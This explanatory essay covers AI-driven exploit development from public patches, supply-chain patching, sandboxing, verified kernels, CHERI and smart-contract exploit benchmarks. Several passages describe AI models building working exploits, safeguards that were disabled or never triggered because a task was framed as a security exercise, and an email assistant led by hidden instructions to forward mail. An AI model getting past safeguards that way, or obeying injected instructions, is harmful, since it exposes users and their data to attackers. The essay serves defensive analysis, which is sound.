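People have known for decades that attackers can turn a repair into an exploit, but few attackers could do it before users updated. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits without help. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish, it built eight exploits that give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Keeping source code secret therefore gives limited protection. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits, though fewer, when it switched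 off their safeguards.

### From a code change to an installed update

A Firefox repair goes through roughly these stages:

1. An engineer writes it and a colleague reviews it.
2. It enters the public source code. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes it there as an ordinary improvement. Mozilla also keeps the bug report private until most users have updated, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain. But anyone can now compare the old code with the new.
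3. People try a pre-release version for several days, because a repair can break something else.
4. Mozilla releases the new version and publishes a list of the vulnerabilities it fixes.
5. Each copy of Firefox downloads the update. Many Linux users get it from the makers of their Linux system instead.
6. The user restarts the browser, which until then runs the old code.

The patch gap lasts from stage 2 to stage 6. Suppose a repair is public for w days before its release, users take u days on average to install it, and an attacker needs a days to build an exploit. If most users update soon and a few are very slow (an exponential curve), the average user is exposed for w − a + u days when the attacker finishes before the release. When the attacker finishes after it, the figure is u × e^(−(a − w)/u). With u = 5, this gives:

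| Days the attacker needs | Days from public repair to release | Average days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.4 |

A repair that is ready at a random moment waits half a release cycle on average, so the middle three rows correspond to releases every four weeks, every two weeks and every week. The faster attacker raises the exposure about eighty-fold. Releasing more often undoes part of that increase, and keeping the repair private until release day undoes more. Most of the remaining exposure comes from the time users take to install the update.

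### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested how cheaply an attacker could use this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment. It used GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August with open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of release. They told it to look for repairs that had not yet reached ordinary users. The model then worked out which changes concerned security and chose how to attack. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, with no click beyond opening the page.

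GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

Firefox has about 200 million users. If an attacker lured one in a million of them to the page, $1,000 would come to $5 per victim. But Epoch also spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment. An attacker who had to repeat that work for a single version would pay over $500 per victim.

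The six successes are also not independent of one another. On the most recent versions, the model had to combine a flaw it had learned about from a repair with an unpublished vulnerability that let it past Firefox's other protections. Epoch reported that vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might have worked. They also make no claim about the overall balance between offense and defense. No provider's safeguards interfered with the Firefox work, which the researchers had presented to the model as a security exercise. Such safeguards would matter little to somebody who runs the model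 on their own computers.

### Shorter gaps and fewer hints

Mozilla had begun to shorten the gap before Epoch published. Sood (2026), in *Firefox is doubling its update pace*, reported in July that users would no longer wait a month for the next version. Clubic reports that Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September, with a smaller update in most of the weeks between.

*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account of Mozilla's plans, which its engineer Bobby Holley explained on 29 October. Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could work out attacks from some of the fixes for bugs that stronger models had found earlier. Since February, Mozilla has released over seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, and each one could show attackers how to break into older versions of Firefox.

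When engineers fix a bug, they usually add a regression test, which checks that the bug has not come back. The test often has to recreate the conditions that trigger the bug, so it can be more useful to an attacker than the repair itself. Mozilla again withholds such tests until users have the patch.

The new idea is to stagger repairs according to the layer of defense they belong to. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the process that displays a web page and another to escape from its sandbox. If repairs for both are public but not yet installed, the attacker can learn both flaws from them. If users install one repair before the other is published, the attacker can learn only one flaw at a time and must find the other unaided, in code that Mozilla has already searched with strong models.

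In Epoch's experiment, the attacks on the latest versions combined one flaw that a repair had revealed with one that no repair had revealed, so spacing out the repairs would not have stopped them. It would still stop attackers who know of no unpublished flaw. If spacing delays a repair, somebody else may find the same bug in the meantime. Holley says Mozilla doesn't want to slow repairs down, and the company has not announced when the new schedule will begin.

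### PHP and Brotli

Mozilla makes Firefox and delivers its updates. But much other software contains code that its sellers didn't write, so one repair to that code has to pass through many companies. Two cases from October 2026 show how this happens.

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 69 percent of the websites whose server language can be identified. Ryan Austin of the security firm calif.io found two critical vulnerabilities in it, now known as php2shell, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, he had access to the model through OpenAI's Daybreak program for defenders and worked with PHP's maintainers on the repair. Headlines listed beside Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), an article of 28 October, suggest that there were signs of the flaw in 2024, that it was difficult to fix, and that there was confusion before the announcement.

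The announcement alarmed governments, and Japan's prime minister urged people to patch. Within days attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, and some broke into decoys that a researcher had set up to observe them. By 26 October CISA had not added either vulnerability to its catalog of those that attackers are using. Another headline reports that US authorities later confirmed real attacks, without giving their scale.

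Hacktron, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, gives two reasons for the lack of mass break-ins. The first is that stolen data is hard to turn into money and thieves risk prison. The second is that each target needs its own version of the exploit. To test the second, Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 needed about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. GLM 5.3 got only part of the way in more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. This was one target, and a vendor ran the test, but it suggests that open models still handle some attacks much worse than the restricted ones do. The need to adapt exploits will protect systems less as open models improve.

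Brotli is a method of compressing data that web servers and browsers use to send pages faster. Many other products include its code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to show that a critical vulnerability in Brotli could let an attacker run code in programs that contain it. Microsoft then issued an unscheduled patch for .NET, its platform for running programs. PowerShell, Microsoft's tool for administrators, and the Windows version of PHP, which includes a copy of Brotli, each needed a separate update. US authorities confirmed that attackers were using the Brotli flaw.

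When the first of these products ships its repair, attackers can learn about the flaw from it and exploit the products that are still unrepaired. PHP's flaws also affect the products that contain it, including firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, which released its corrected versions in stages. A dental clinic may well own a firewall without knowing that it contains PHP, and will have to wait for the firewall's maker to release a repair.

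### Maintainers and the people who check their work

Somebody has to write or accept a repair before it can be installed on running systems. The companies that build products on open-source code could pay for that work, but each benefits just as much if another company pays. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read the memory of servers running OpenSSL. The OpenSSL project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then set up a joint fund through the Linux Foundation, and in 2022 the German government began paying for work on widely used open-source code through its Sovereign Tech Fund.

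Fixing the backlog need not cost much. About 4,460 of the open-source vulnerabilities that Anthropic had identified by the end of November lacked a confirmed patch. If each took a maintainer three days to fix, the backlog would take about 61 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that is about $12 million, half of what a proof at seL4's rate would cost for the booking program alone. Three days is a guess, and even with enough money, it takes time to find or train people who understand a neglected library. But the AI companies that create the backlog could afford to reduce it, as could the companies that depend on the code.

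Reviewers are scarce too, and patches written by AI still need them. OpenAI reported 304 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and attached a suggested repair to each, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Maintainers therefore have much less code to write, but they still have to review every repair. Companies employ many of the kernel's developers and can assign people to review, while a small library may have one volunteer.

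Attackers also target overworked maintainers. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library that comes with most Linux systems. An attacker had spent about two years making useful contributions until the library's tired maintainer let him publish releases. A second reviewer, paid for the work, would have made the attack harder. AI review might help too, but if a project accepts patches because an AI approves them, attackers can try to fool the AI.

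### Defenders' head start

AI companies decide who gets the strongest models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Cyber only to some of its approved customers, though it plans to give all of them access. In August even Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM 5.3's weights by two weeks and gave some security partners the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

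AISI has estimated the length of such a head start by comparing models on its cyber tasks. GLM 5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the sudden gains of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla can make good use of a four-month head start because its repairs reach most users within weeks. It says early access to the model exposed many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The head start helps much less when a machine is updated only once a year. It also goes mostly to large organizations, since a firm like the booking company is unlikely to be among the selected customers. That is uncomfortable for people who support d/acc because it spreads power, but giving everyone the model at once would also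 give it to attackers.

### Updates that install themselves, and devices that get none

Software makers can do the most to shorten the last stage of the patch gap. Firefox normally updates itself, so its users only need to restart it. Servers are harder to update. Hacktron cites old programs that need an old version of PHP, owners who can't accept the downtime, and a lack of staff as obstacles, and says some systems stay vulnerable for months or years. The 300 clinics that never installed the new booking program would have been safe if the company had built in automatic updates.

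Automatic updates carry their own risks. In 2020 customers of SolarWinds, which sells network management software, installed an update in which attackers had hidden a backdoor. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A maker can reduce the risk of a faulty update by updating a few machines first, but the rest then wait longer for the repair. Automatic updates also give whoever controls the update channel power over every machine that installs updates from it, which is the kind of dependence that d/acc is meant to avoid.

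The patch gap never closes on a device without support. Mozilla will stop supporting Firefox ESR 115, the version for people on Windows 7 and 8 and on macOS releases from 2016 to 2018, after March 2027. It will keep publishing repairs for newer versions, and many of those repairs will reveal flaws that the old browser shares. Each year, AI makes it easier for attackers to use that information.

Manufacturers could support their products for longer, governments could require a minimum support period, and owners could disconnect or replace old equipment. Of the three, owners have the least information and often the least money. Many don't know that support has ended, because the device still works.

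### Buyers who can't see what they are buying

A clinic choosing between two booking programs can compare prices and features, but it can't tell which one has a flaw in the name field. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this effect in the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognize quality won't pay extra for it, and sellers stop offering it. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that the software market works the same way.

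Suppose attackers break into 20 of the 2,000 clinics each year, and each break-in does $60,000 of harm, mostly to patients. Suppose also that translating the program into Rust would cost $31,000 and prevent half of the break-ins. That would save patients and clinics $600,000 a year. But if the company loses only one customer, worth $1,000, from each break-in, the translation would save it $10,000 a year. The company would need more than three years to recover its money, and it could instead spend the $31,000 on a feature that wins customers this spring.

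Cheaper programming doesn't change this by itself. Suppose the company has a yearly budget of $100,000 and spends $90,000 on nine new features and the rest on security scanning. AI then makes both ten times cheaper. If the company keeps the same split, it gets 90 features and ten times as much scanning, spread over ten times as much new code. Each line gets the same scrutiny, so there are ten times as many new flaws. This is roughly how Buterin expects makers of unimportant software to behave.

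Browser makers have behaved differently. Mozilla has put much of what it gained from AI into security, shipping many more fixes and releasing faster. Google moved Android to Rust and now updates Chrome every week. Both companies are attacked constantly, employ people who understand the threat, and lose users if their browser becomes known as unsafe. The argument about features is therefore strongest for companies that rarely hear about the harm their products cause.

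Since April 2024, British law has required makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet to state how long they will provide security updates. Buyers can compare the dates when updates end, but they can't tell from those dates how many flaws a device has.

### Liability

Under Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment, owners and their insurers would demand safer products. But an owner such as a clinic can't inspect the code, and the European Union has put most of the duty on manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products with digital elements, from cameras to installed software. Under the Act's timetable, the first duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within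 14 days of a repair becoming available.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027:

- Makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- They must provide free security updates throughout a support period, which is at least five years unless people will use the product for less, and must tell buyers when it ends.
- Where it is appropriate, updates must install automatically by default, with a way to opt out.
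- They must list the main components in their software and report flaws they find in them to whoever maintains the component.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to list components would have helped in October, when every seller had to find out whether its products contained Brotli.

Security experts objected in 2023 that the 24-hour rule would give governments a collection of unrepaired vulnerabilities, which spies or thieves might obtain. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report. Open-source developers feared that volunteers would become liable for other people's products, so the Act exempts software shared without a commercial purpose. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and can't be fined. A company that puts a free library into a product is responsible for it, which gives the company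 a reason to pay the library's maintainer but no obligation to do so.

A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving negligence, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update. The booking company's most likely failure, a leak of patients' records, falls outside the directive but under data protection law, which makes the clinic primarily responsible for the records.

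In the United States, software licenses usually disclaim responsibility for most damage. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed shifting liability to software makers, which would require Congress to pass a law.

The European rules also do not fully cover equipment already in use. If a clinic buys a network camera in 2026, the rules do not require its maker to provide updates unless the maker substantially changes the design after December 2027. The maker must still report any attacks that exploit the camera.

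## Isolation and a small trusted core

Many machines will run software with known holes for months, and a camera whose maker has stopped updating it will do so for as long as it is in use. This matters less if the faulty program can't reach anything valuable, and Buterin bases much of his hope for computer security on that idea. He accepts that buggy software is often better than none, but he expects software to keep dividing into an insecure edge and a secure core. Programs at the edge run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. The core decides what each program may reach, so it still protects the user when an edge program fails, but a failure in the core exposes the user's money and data.

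Developers should therefore keep the core as small as they can and put the extra work AI can do into checking it more strictly. Buterin's candidates for the core are the operating system's kernel or part of it, Ethereum, the hardware for computations that don't need top speed, and the systems that run internet-connected devices.

### An invoice that takes over its viewer

Suppose a bookkeeper opens an emailed invoice in a document viewer that has a memory bug. An attacker built the file to exploit the bug, so the viewer now runs the attacker's instructions. On an ordinary office computer, the viewer can often do whatever the bookkeeper can, including reading her files and sending them to the attacker.

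In Buterin's architecture, the viewer can read this one file, draw in one window and ask a few other programs for help. The attacker might try the following:

1. Open the patients' records. The viewer has to ask the kernel, which finds no permission and refuses.
2. Read the email program's memory. The processor checks each access against a table that the kernel wrote for the viewer, and the email program's memory isn't in it.
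3. Send data to a server. The viewer has no permission to use the network.
4. Send the kernel malformed requests and hope to trigger a bug. If this works, the attacker controls the whole machine. This is where a proof like seL4's is most valuable, because it covers every request a program could make.
5. Trick a more powerful program. The computer may have a service that makes small previews of files. If the viewer asks it for a preview of the patients' records, and the service opens the file with its own permissions, the attacker gets the records although the kernel made no mistake.

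Engineers call the preview service in the fifth case a confused deputy. The fix is to require the viewer to pass along its own access to a file with each request, since it can't pass along access it doesn't have. This moves the responsibility to whoever grants access. *Landlock*, a discussion about the Linux sandbox of that name, says the sandbox doesn't restrict access that a sandboxed program has received from outside.

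If all five attempts fail, the attacker still controls a window on the bookkeeper's screen. The viewer can display a message saying that the invoice is locked and that she must enter her email password on a certain website. If the viewer stays open for the next document, it can also show a supplier's genuine invoice with the attacker's bank account number. Starting a fresh viewer for every file prevents the second attack, but the kernel can't prevent the first because displaying text is the viewer's job.

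### Browsers and the kernel under them

Of the programs most people use, browsers come closest to this design. Chrome has run web pages in separate processes with few permissions since 2008. That year, Adam Barth and other Chrome designers estimated that this would have contained about 70 percent of the browser vulnerabilities that let attackers run their own code. They were judging their own work, but attacks on browsers have since become much more expensive because attackers need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

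In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits how processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. A web page could use the traces of wrong guesses to read other data in the same process, which might belong to another site. Google responded by giving each site its own process in Chrome, which it said increased memory use by 10 to 13 percent.

Researchers have escaped from browser sandboxes, including Firefox's. One weakness is that the sandbox depends on the operating system. trackr.live's *Ubuntu’s userns Mediation Is a Tripwire, Not a Wall* describes how a Linux feature that Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, uses to build its sandbox can also help attackers. The feature lets an ordinary program act as an administrator inside an enclosure. The program gains no administrator powers outside the enclosure, but it can reach parts of the kernel that only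 administrators could otherwise use, and some of those parts have bugs that attackers can exploit.

The Linux kernel has around 45 million lines of code. This is inferred from Klaus (2026), *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, which puts the kernel's Rust at over 90,000 lines, or about 0.2 percent of the total. Most of the kernel's code is drivers for hardware that any given computer doesn't have. But even the part that checks small programs before Linux runs them inside the kernel has more than 22,000 lines, two and a half times as many as the C code of seL4.

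Cloud companies often run different customers' programs in containers, which share one kernel. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security firm Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026 and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. The count exaggerates the danger because the kernel's maintainers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security. Depthfirst also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells protection. But one serious bug is enough to break the isolation between containers. XBOW, whose AI system looks for ways to break into software, found a serious bug in kernel code that used to run only on IBM mainframes. A redesign had made the code reachable on ordinary computers, but few people had examined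 it there. A program with the right to manage the network could use the bug to take over the machine.

Cybernews reports that experts recommend small virtual machines instead, because each has its own kernel and the processor helps to separate them. But these machines also depend on the host's kernel. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes an escape from Firecracker, Amazon's deliberately small program for running them. The flaw was in the host kernel's network code, which handles packets from the virtual machines, rather than in Firecracker itself. The researcher had run Firecracker with full administrator rights and without the extra sandbox it is meant to have. Amazon's own cloud services were unaffected. The extra sandbox might have limited the damage, but the host's owner still has to update the kernel, because nothing inside the virtual machine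 can repair it.

### A filter with a hole

Linux also lets a program give up access to parts of the kernel. A program normally opens a file or sends data by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A feature called seccomp runs a filter on each call and can refuse it. A newer, faster interface, io_uring, lets a program place many requests in a queue that the kernel reads directly. The seccomp filter doesn't check these requests, so a program barred from opening files could still open one through the queue. Corbet (2026), in *Task-level io_uring restrictions*, reports that applications relying on seccomp therefore turned io_uring off entirely.

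Leemhuis reports that Linux 7.0 added a filter for the queue. According to the manual page published by Arch Linux, a short program for each kind of operation checks the details of a request and returns zero to refuse it or any other number to allow it.

In October 2026 Runtime Verification announced a way around the new filter. Natalie Klaus found it by writing down exactly what the filter should see. A filter can apply a perfect rule and still approve the wrong thing if the kernel gives it a wrong or incomplete description of the request. Klaus supplied a demonstration, and a repair was in the main version of Linux within a day. The specification step of formal methods had exposed a hole in a security boundary in the same year that Linux gained it. This is one case, from a company that sells this kind of work. It also shows why a core has to stay simple. A faster way of making requests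 opened a hole in an existing sandbox, and the code written to close that hole had a hole of its own.

### Making the core smaller

Researchers have verified xv6, a much smaller kernel used for teaching, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Their proof covers how several processor cores share the kernel's data. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop their method, and they found 11 bugs. At the same rate, verifying Linux would take about 1,900 years, which is probably an underestimate because the parts of a large program affect each other in more ways. seL4 is fit for real products, but its proof currently applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and most phones have several.

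A small kernel leaves out drivers, file systems and network code, which run as separate programs with limited permissions. Linux can still run in one compartment, as it did on the Little Bird helicopter, so the owner keeps all the old software. A security flaw in Linux then exposes only what that compartment can reach. But if the compartment holds both a user's email and her banking, the verified kernel does not protect one from the other.

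Each boundary also takes time to cross. Suppose a request to a driver and its reply take 1,000 steps of a processor that performs three billion steps a second. A network driver that handles a million packets a second, with one packet per request, would use a third of a processor core to cross the boundary. Handling 50 packets per request cuts that to under 1 percent of a core, but each packet may then wait longer. Linux Journal's *Google's Kage Project Rethinks Linux Kernel Security With Isolated Device Drivers* describes another approach, which Google is trying. Drivers stay inside the Linux kernel, but a compiler restricts their instructions so that they can use only their own region of memory. Early versions work with storage, network and Wi-Fi drivers. The developers are still studying the effect on speed, and graphics drivers remain an open problem.

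### Pointers that carry their own limits

CHERI, a research project led by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, puts some of the checking into the processor. In ordinary C, a pointer is only an address. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, also contains the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, a capability takes 128 bits instead of 64, plus a one-bit tag that shows it is genuine.

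Before each use of a capability, the processor checks that its tag is set, that it isn't sealed against use, that it permits this kind of access, and that the address is within its limits. If any check fails, the processor stops the access. A program can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them. If an attacker overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, so the forged pointer can't be used to access memory.

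In the booking form example, suppose the visitor's record starts at address 1000, the name fills addresses 1000 to 1063, and the mark for patient or staff is at 1064. With limits around the name alone, writing the 65th character would stop the program. But CHERI's C compiler normally sets the limits around the whole record, because some C programs deliberately move from one field to the next. A long name would then still overwrite the mark unless the company chose a stricter setting. Stopping use-after-frees also requires extra software that finds and disables old capabilities.

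Arm built an experimental processor with these features, called Morello. Before Arm made the chip, researchers proved in Isabelle that no code can gain capabilities beyond those it could derive from the ones it could already reach. The guarantee lasts until control passes to another part of the system through one of the permitted routes. Arm's description of the processor's instructions had 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 in Isabelle. The main proof took about 24 person-months after 23 months of preparation. In the process, the researchers found three mistakes that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm corrected them before making the chip. The proof covers the design of the instructions, but not side channels or the circuits that carry the instructions out. It also assumes that the system software that assigns memory is correct.

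CHERI would let companies protect old C code without translating it, and researchers have ported about six million lines with few changes. Morello was a research machine, but Codasip, a processor design company, announced a CHERI design for other chipmakers in 2023, and SCI Semiconductor announced a small chip for embedded devices in 2024. A clinic would need a new processor and software compiled for it, so it couldn't get this protection through an update alone.

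### Looking at the chip

A proof about a design doesn't show that the factory built the chip to that design. In 2023 the hardware engineer Andrew Huang described IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), a way to look inside a chip without damaging it. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so if a chip is mounted face down with its back uncovered, a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits from behind. The owner can then compare the picture with the design or with other copies of the chip.

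The light's wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimeter, many times the size of a modern transistor, so the pictures can reveal a large added circuit but not a change to a few transistors. Many chips also have covered backs, so manufacturers would have to make them inspectable. Random checks could still deter large-scale tampering. If one chip in a hundred had an added circuit that the camera can see, inspecting 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Someone who replaced only the clinic's chip would almost certainly escape such a check.

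### A bank account and an email account

A small core could protect the clinic's bank account better than its email, because the most important rule for the account is simple: no payment leaves unless the bookkeeper has approved its recipient and amount. A separate device with a secret key, a small screen and a button could enforce this. Some banks' card readers and the devices that guard cryptocurrency work roughly this way. An attacker who controls the browser, or even all of Linux, could request a payment but not approve it. The device needs so little code that a bank with millions of customers could afford to prove that code correct.

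But the bookkeeper may still approve the wrong payment. If the attacker's account number is on the invoice, the device shows the same number and she presses the button. She could catch the fraud by calling the supplier on a number she already has, and some banks check whether the account belongs to the named recipient. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* attributes about 80 percent of a year's cryptocurrency losses to causes outside the blockchain code, such as stolen keys and deceived people. A device like this makes keys much harder to steal, but attackers can still deceive its owner. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from the KelpDAO bridge, a service that moves money between blockchains. According to Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain did what its specification required, and the break-in happened in the systems around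 them.

Email is harder to protect this way because a mail program has to read every message, and a thief wants the same access. If an attacker takes over the program, a sandbox protects the rest of the computer but not the mail. Developers could split the program so that each message opens in its own sandbox and the part that searches all the mail can't send anything. An AI assistant that reads the mail, answers it and pays bills would undo this separation. A message with hidden instructions might cause it to forward the others, using only permissions its user gave it.

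The clinic's core also doesn't control the computers of its email provider or its bank. If the bank lets people register a new payment device through an emailed link, a thief with the bookkeeper's email password can register one. The bank can prevent this by requiring approval on the old device, but then it needs another procedure for customers who have lost their old device, and a thief can try to deceive the employee who handles those requests.

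Supporters of a small core will add to the pressure to enlarge it. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, wants the core to be small, but its list for cryptocurrency alone includes consensus, bridges, wallets, token accounting, virtual machines, compilers and the circuits behind cryptographic proofs. A flaw in any of these can lose people's money, so there is a case for including each one. Together they are far larger than seL4.

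## Smart contracts as a test of the claim

Few working programs are as close to Buterin's small core as a smart contract, which pays out money without a person or password in between. If AI makes software easier to defend than to attack, smart contracts should be among the first programs where that advantage appears.

### Why contracts make a sharp test

Most contracts are short, and anyone can read them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real thefts from contracts between 2020 and 2026. Public websites show the contract's source code in 79 percent of these cases, and for the rest a tool can reconstruct rough source from the machine code. Anyone can also copy a blockchain as it stood at a given moment, with every balance, and practice an attack on the copy. The practice run is realistic because every computer on the network gets the same result from the same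 transaction. Researchers test AI models this way and can measure success in dollars.

Thefts are public too. A clinic may never learn that someone copied its records, but everybody can see money leave a contract.

Of the 541 contracts in the collection, 388 had no way to replace their code after launch. The others use a proxy, a contract that keeps the money and forwards each request to a second contract, which the owner can swap for a repaired one. But whoever controls the swap can also install code that takes the money. Without a proxy, Buterin's third premise, that a repaired bug stays repaired, is of little use after launch. The developers have to find the bugs before then, and attackers can use every later AI model to look for the ones they missed.

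In other ways, contracts are unlike ordinary software. The thief gets money at once and doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen records. A transaction either completes or has no effect, so a failed attempt costs only a small fee. An attacker can even use a flash loan to borrow millions without collateral, as long as the same transaction repays it. Many browser bugs are memory errors, but Huang and colleagues sort the thefts they studied into five causes, none of which is a memory error. Contracts therefore test how well AI handles mistakes of logic and arithmetic, and are much weaker evidence about browsers.

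### AI as the thief

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets the contract's source code, a copy of the blockchain from before the theft and a million units of the blockchain's currency. It has an hour to write a script that increases its balance by at least 0.1 units. Ten models had eight attempts at each contract, and together they robbed 207 of the 405, taking a simulated $550.1 million.

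Some of these thefts may have been in the models' training data. On thefts that happened after the training data ended, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 13 of 20 cases and took $3.7 million. The researchers found that the models' revenue from thefts in 2025 had doubled about every 1.3 months. But two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the money, so the trend depends heavily on whether a model cracked one of them.

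Somebody had already exploited a vulnerability in each of these contracts. To see what an attacker would find without a known exploit, the team started from the 9.4 million contracts launched on one blockchain in six months of 2025. They kept 2,849 actively traded tokens with published source code and at least $1,000 in liquidity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new vulnerabilities. One was in a function meant to calculate a holder's rewards. Its developers forgot the keyword that makes a function read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The other let anybody claim trading fees if the token's creator had named no recipient.

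The two exploits would have brought in $3,694. Scanning all the contracts once with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so the profit was about $109 per exploit. The attacker paid $1,738 for each vulnerability because nearly all of the scans found nothing, while either developer could have scanned their own contract for $1.22. This supports the Hacker News readers who objected to Breunig that attackers and defenders don't face the same costs.

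The developers of the first vulnerable contract didn't reply to the researchers, and the developers of the second had left no contact details. A volunteer rescued the money from the first contract. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the second, a thief also found it and took about $1,000.

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 thefts from 2026 (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. They estimated the doubling time since Opus 4.5 at 0.7 months. The sample is small, and the model had eight attempts at each contract, but an attacker with a copy of the blockchain can make as many attempts as they can pay for.

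### EVMbench and its critics

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, covers defense as well. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits, mostly open contests in which auditors compete to find bugs. An agent may have to find the vulnerabilities, repair them without breaking the contract, or use them to steal. The original version had 120 vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores from that version:

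| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% (71.0% in the revised version) |
| Find | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Repair | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |

GPT-5, about six months older, scored only 33.3 percent at stealing money. OpenAI noticed that agents looking for bugs sometimes stopped after finding one, while agents told to steal had a clear goal of continuing until the money was gone.

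Security firms found fault with the test. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, reported that at least four of the vulnerabilities labeled high severity can't be exploited in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) objected in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that most of the audits were old enough that the models could have read them in training. They assembled 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But when five agents tried to carry out the thefts, with six hours for each theft, all 110 attempts failed.

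That result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where an older model had exploited 13 of 20 contracts. Differences in setup probably explain much of the gap. Peng and colleagues made the agents gather the blockchain data and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, while SCONE-bench supplied the data, a large starting balance and a tool for finding the best way to trade tokens. A professional thief can build such tools once and use them on every target, so the failures in March are weak evidence of safety. One of the three researchers also works for BlockSec, a security firm that benefits if human auditors are still needed.

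Their results also bear on the race between searchers. Eight agents looked for the 22 flaws. Each found about half of them on average, but all eight missed the same four. If their misses had been independent, the chance that all eight would miss a given flaw would have been less than 1 in 200, and probably none would have escaped. Half of the agents used the same model, which explains part of the overlap. The four flaws also typically involved several contracts at once, or trust in some outside service. These look like the hard bugs that worried us in the race model. Twenty scans at $1.22 each would cost a developer about $25 and remove most of the easy bugs, but they could leave some of the hard ones.

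### AI as the repairer

Huang and colleagues tested separately how well AI agents could find flaws, exploit them and repair them. The agent with the best overall results, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, identified 37.5 percent of the flaws and scored 43.7 percent on carrying out the thefts, at $2.39 per attempt. It repaired only 23.4 percent of the 94 contracts on which the researchers could test a repair. A repair counted if it stopped the original attack and still let honest users' past transactions go through.

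Many repairs stopped the attack but failed the second condition. A function that refuses every user, for example, is secure but useless. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the attack in 47.9 percent of cases, but about half of those broke something for honest users. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9 percent of cases but passed both tests in only 1.1 percent.

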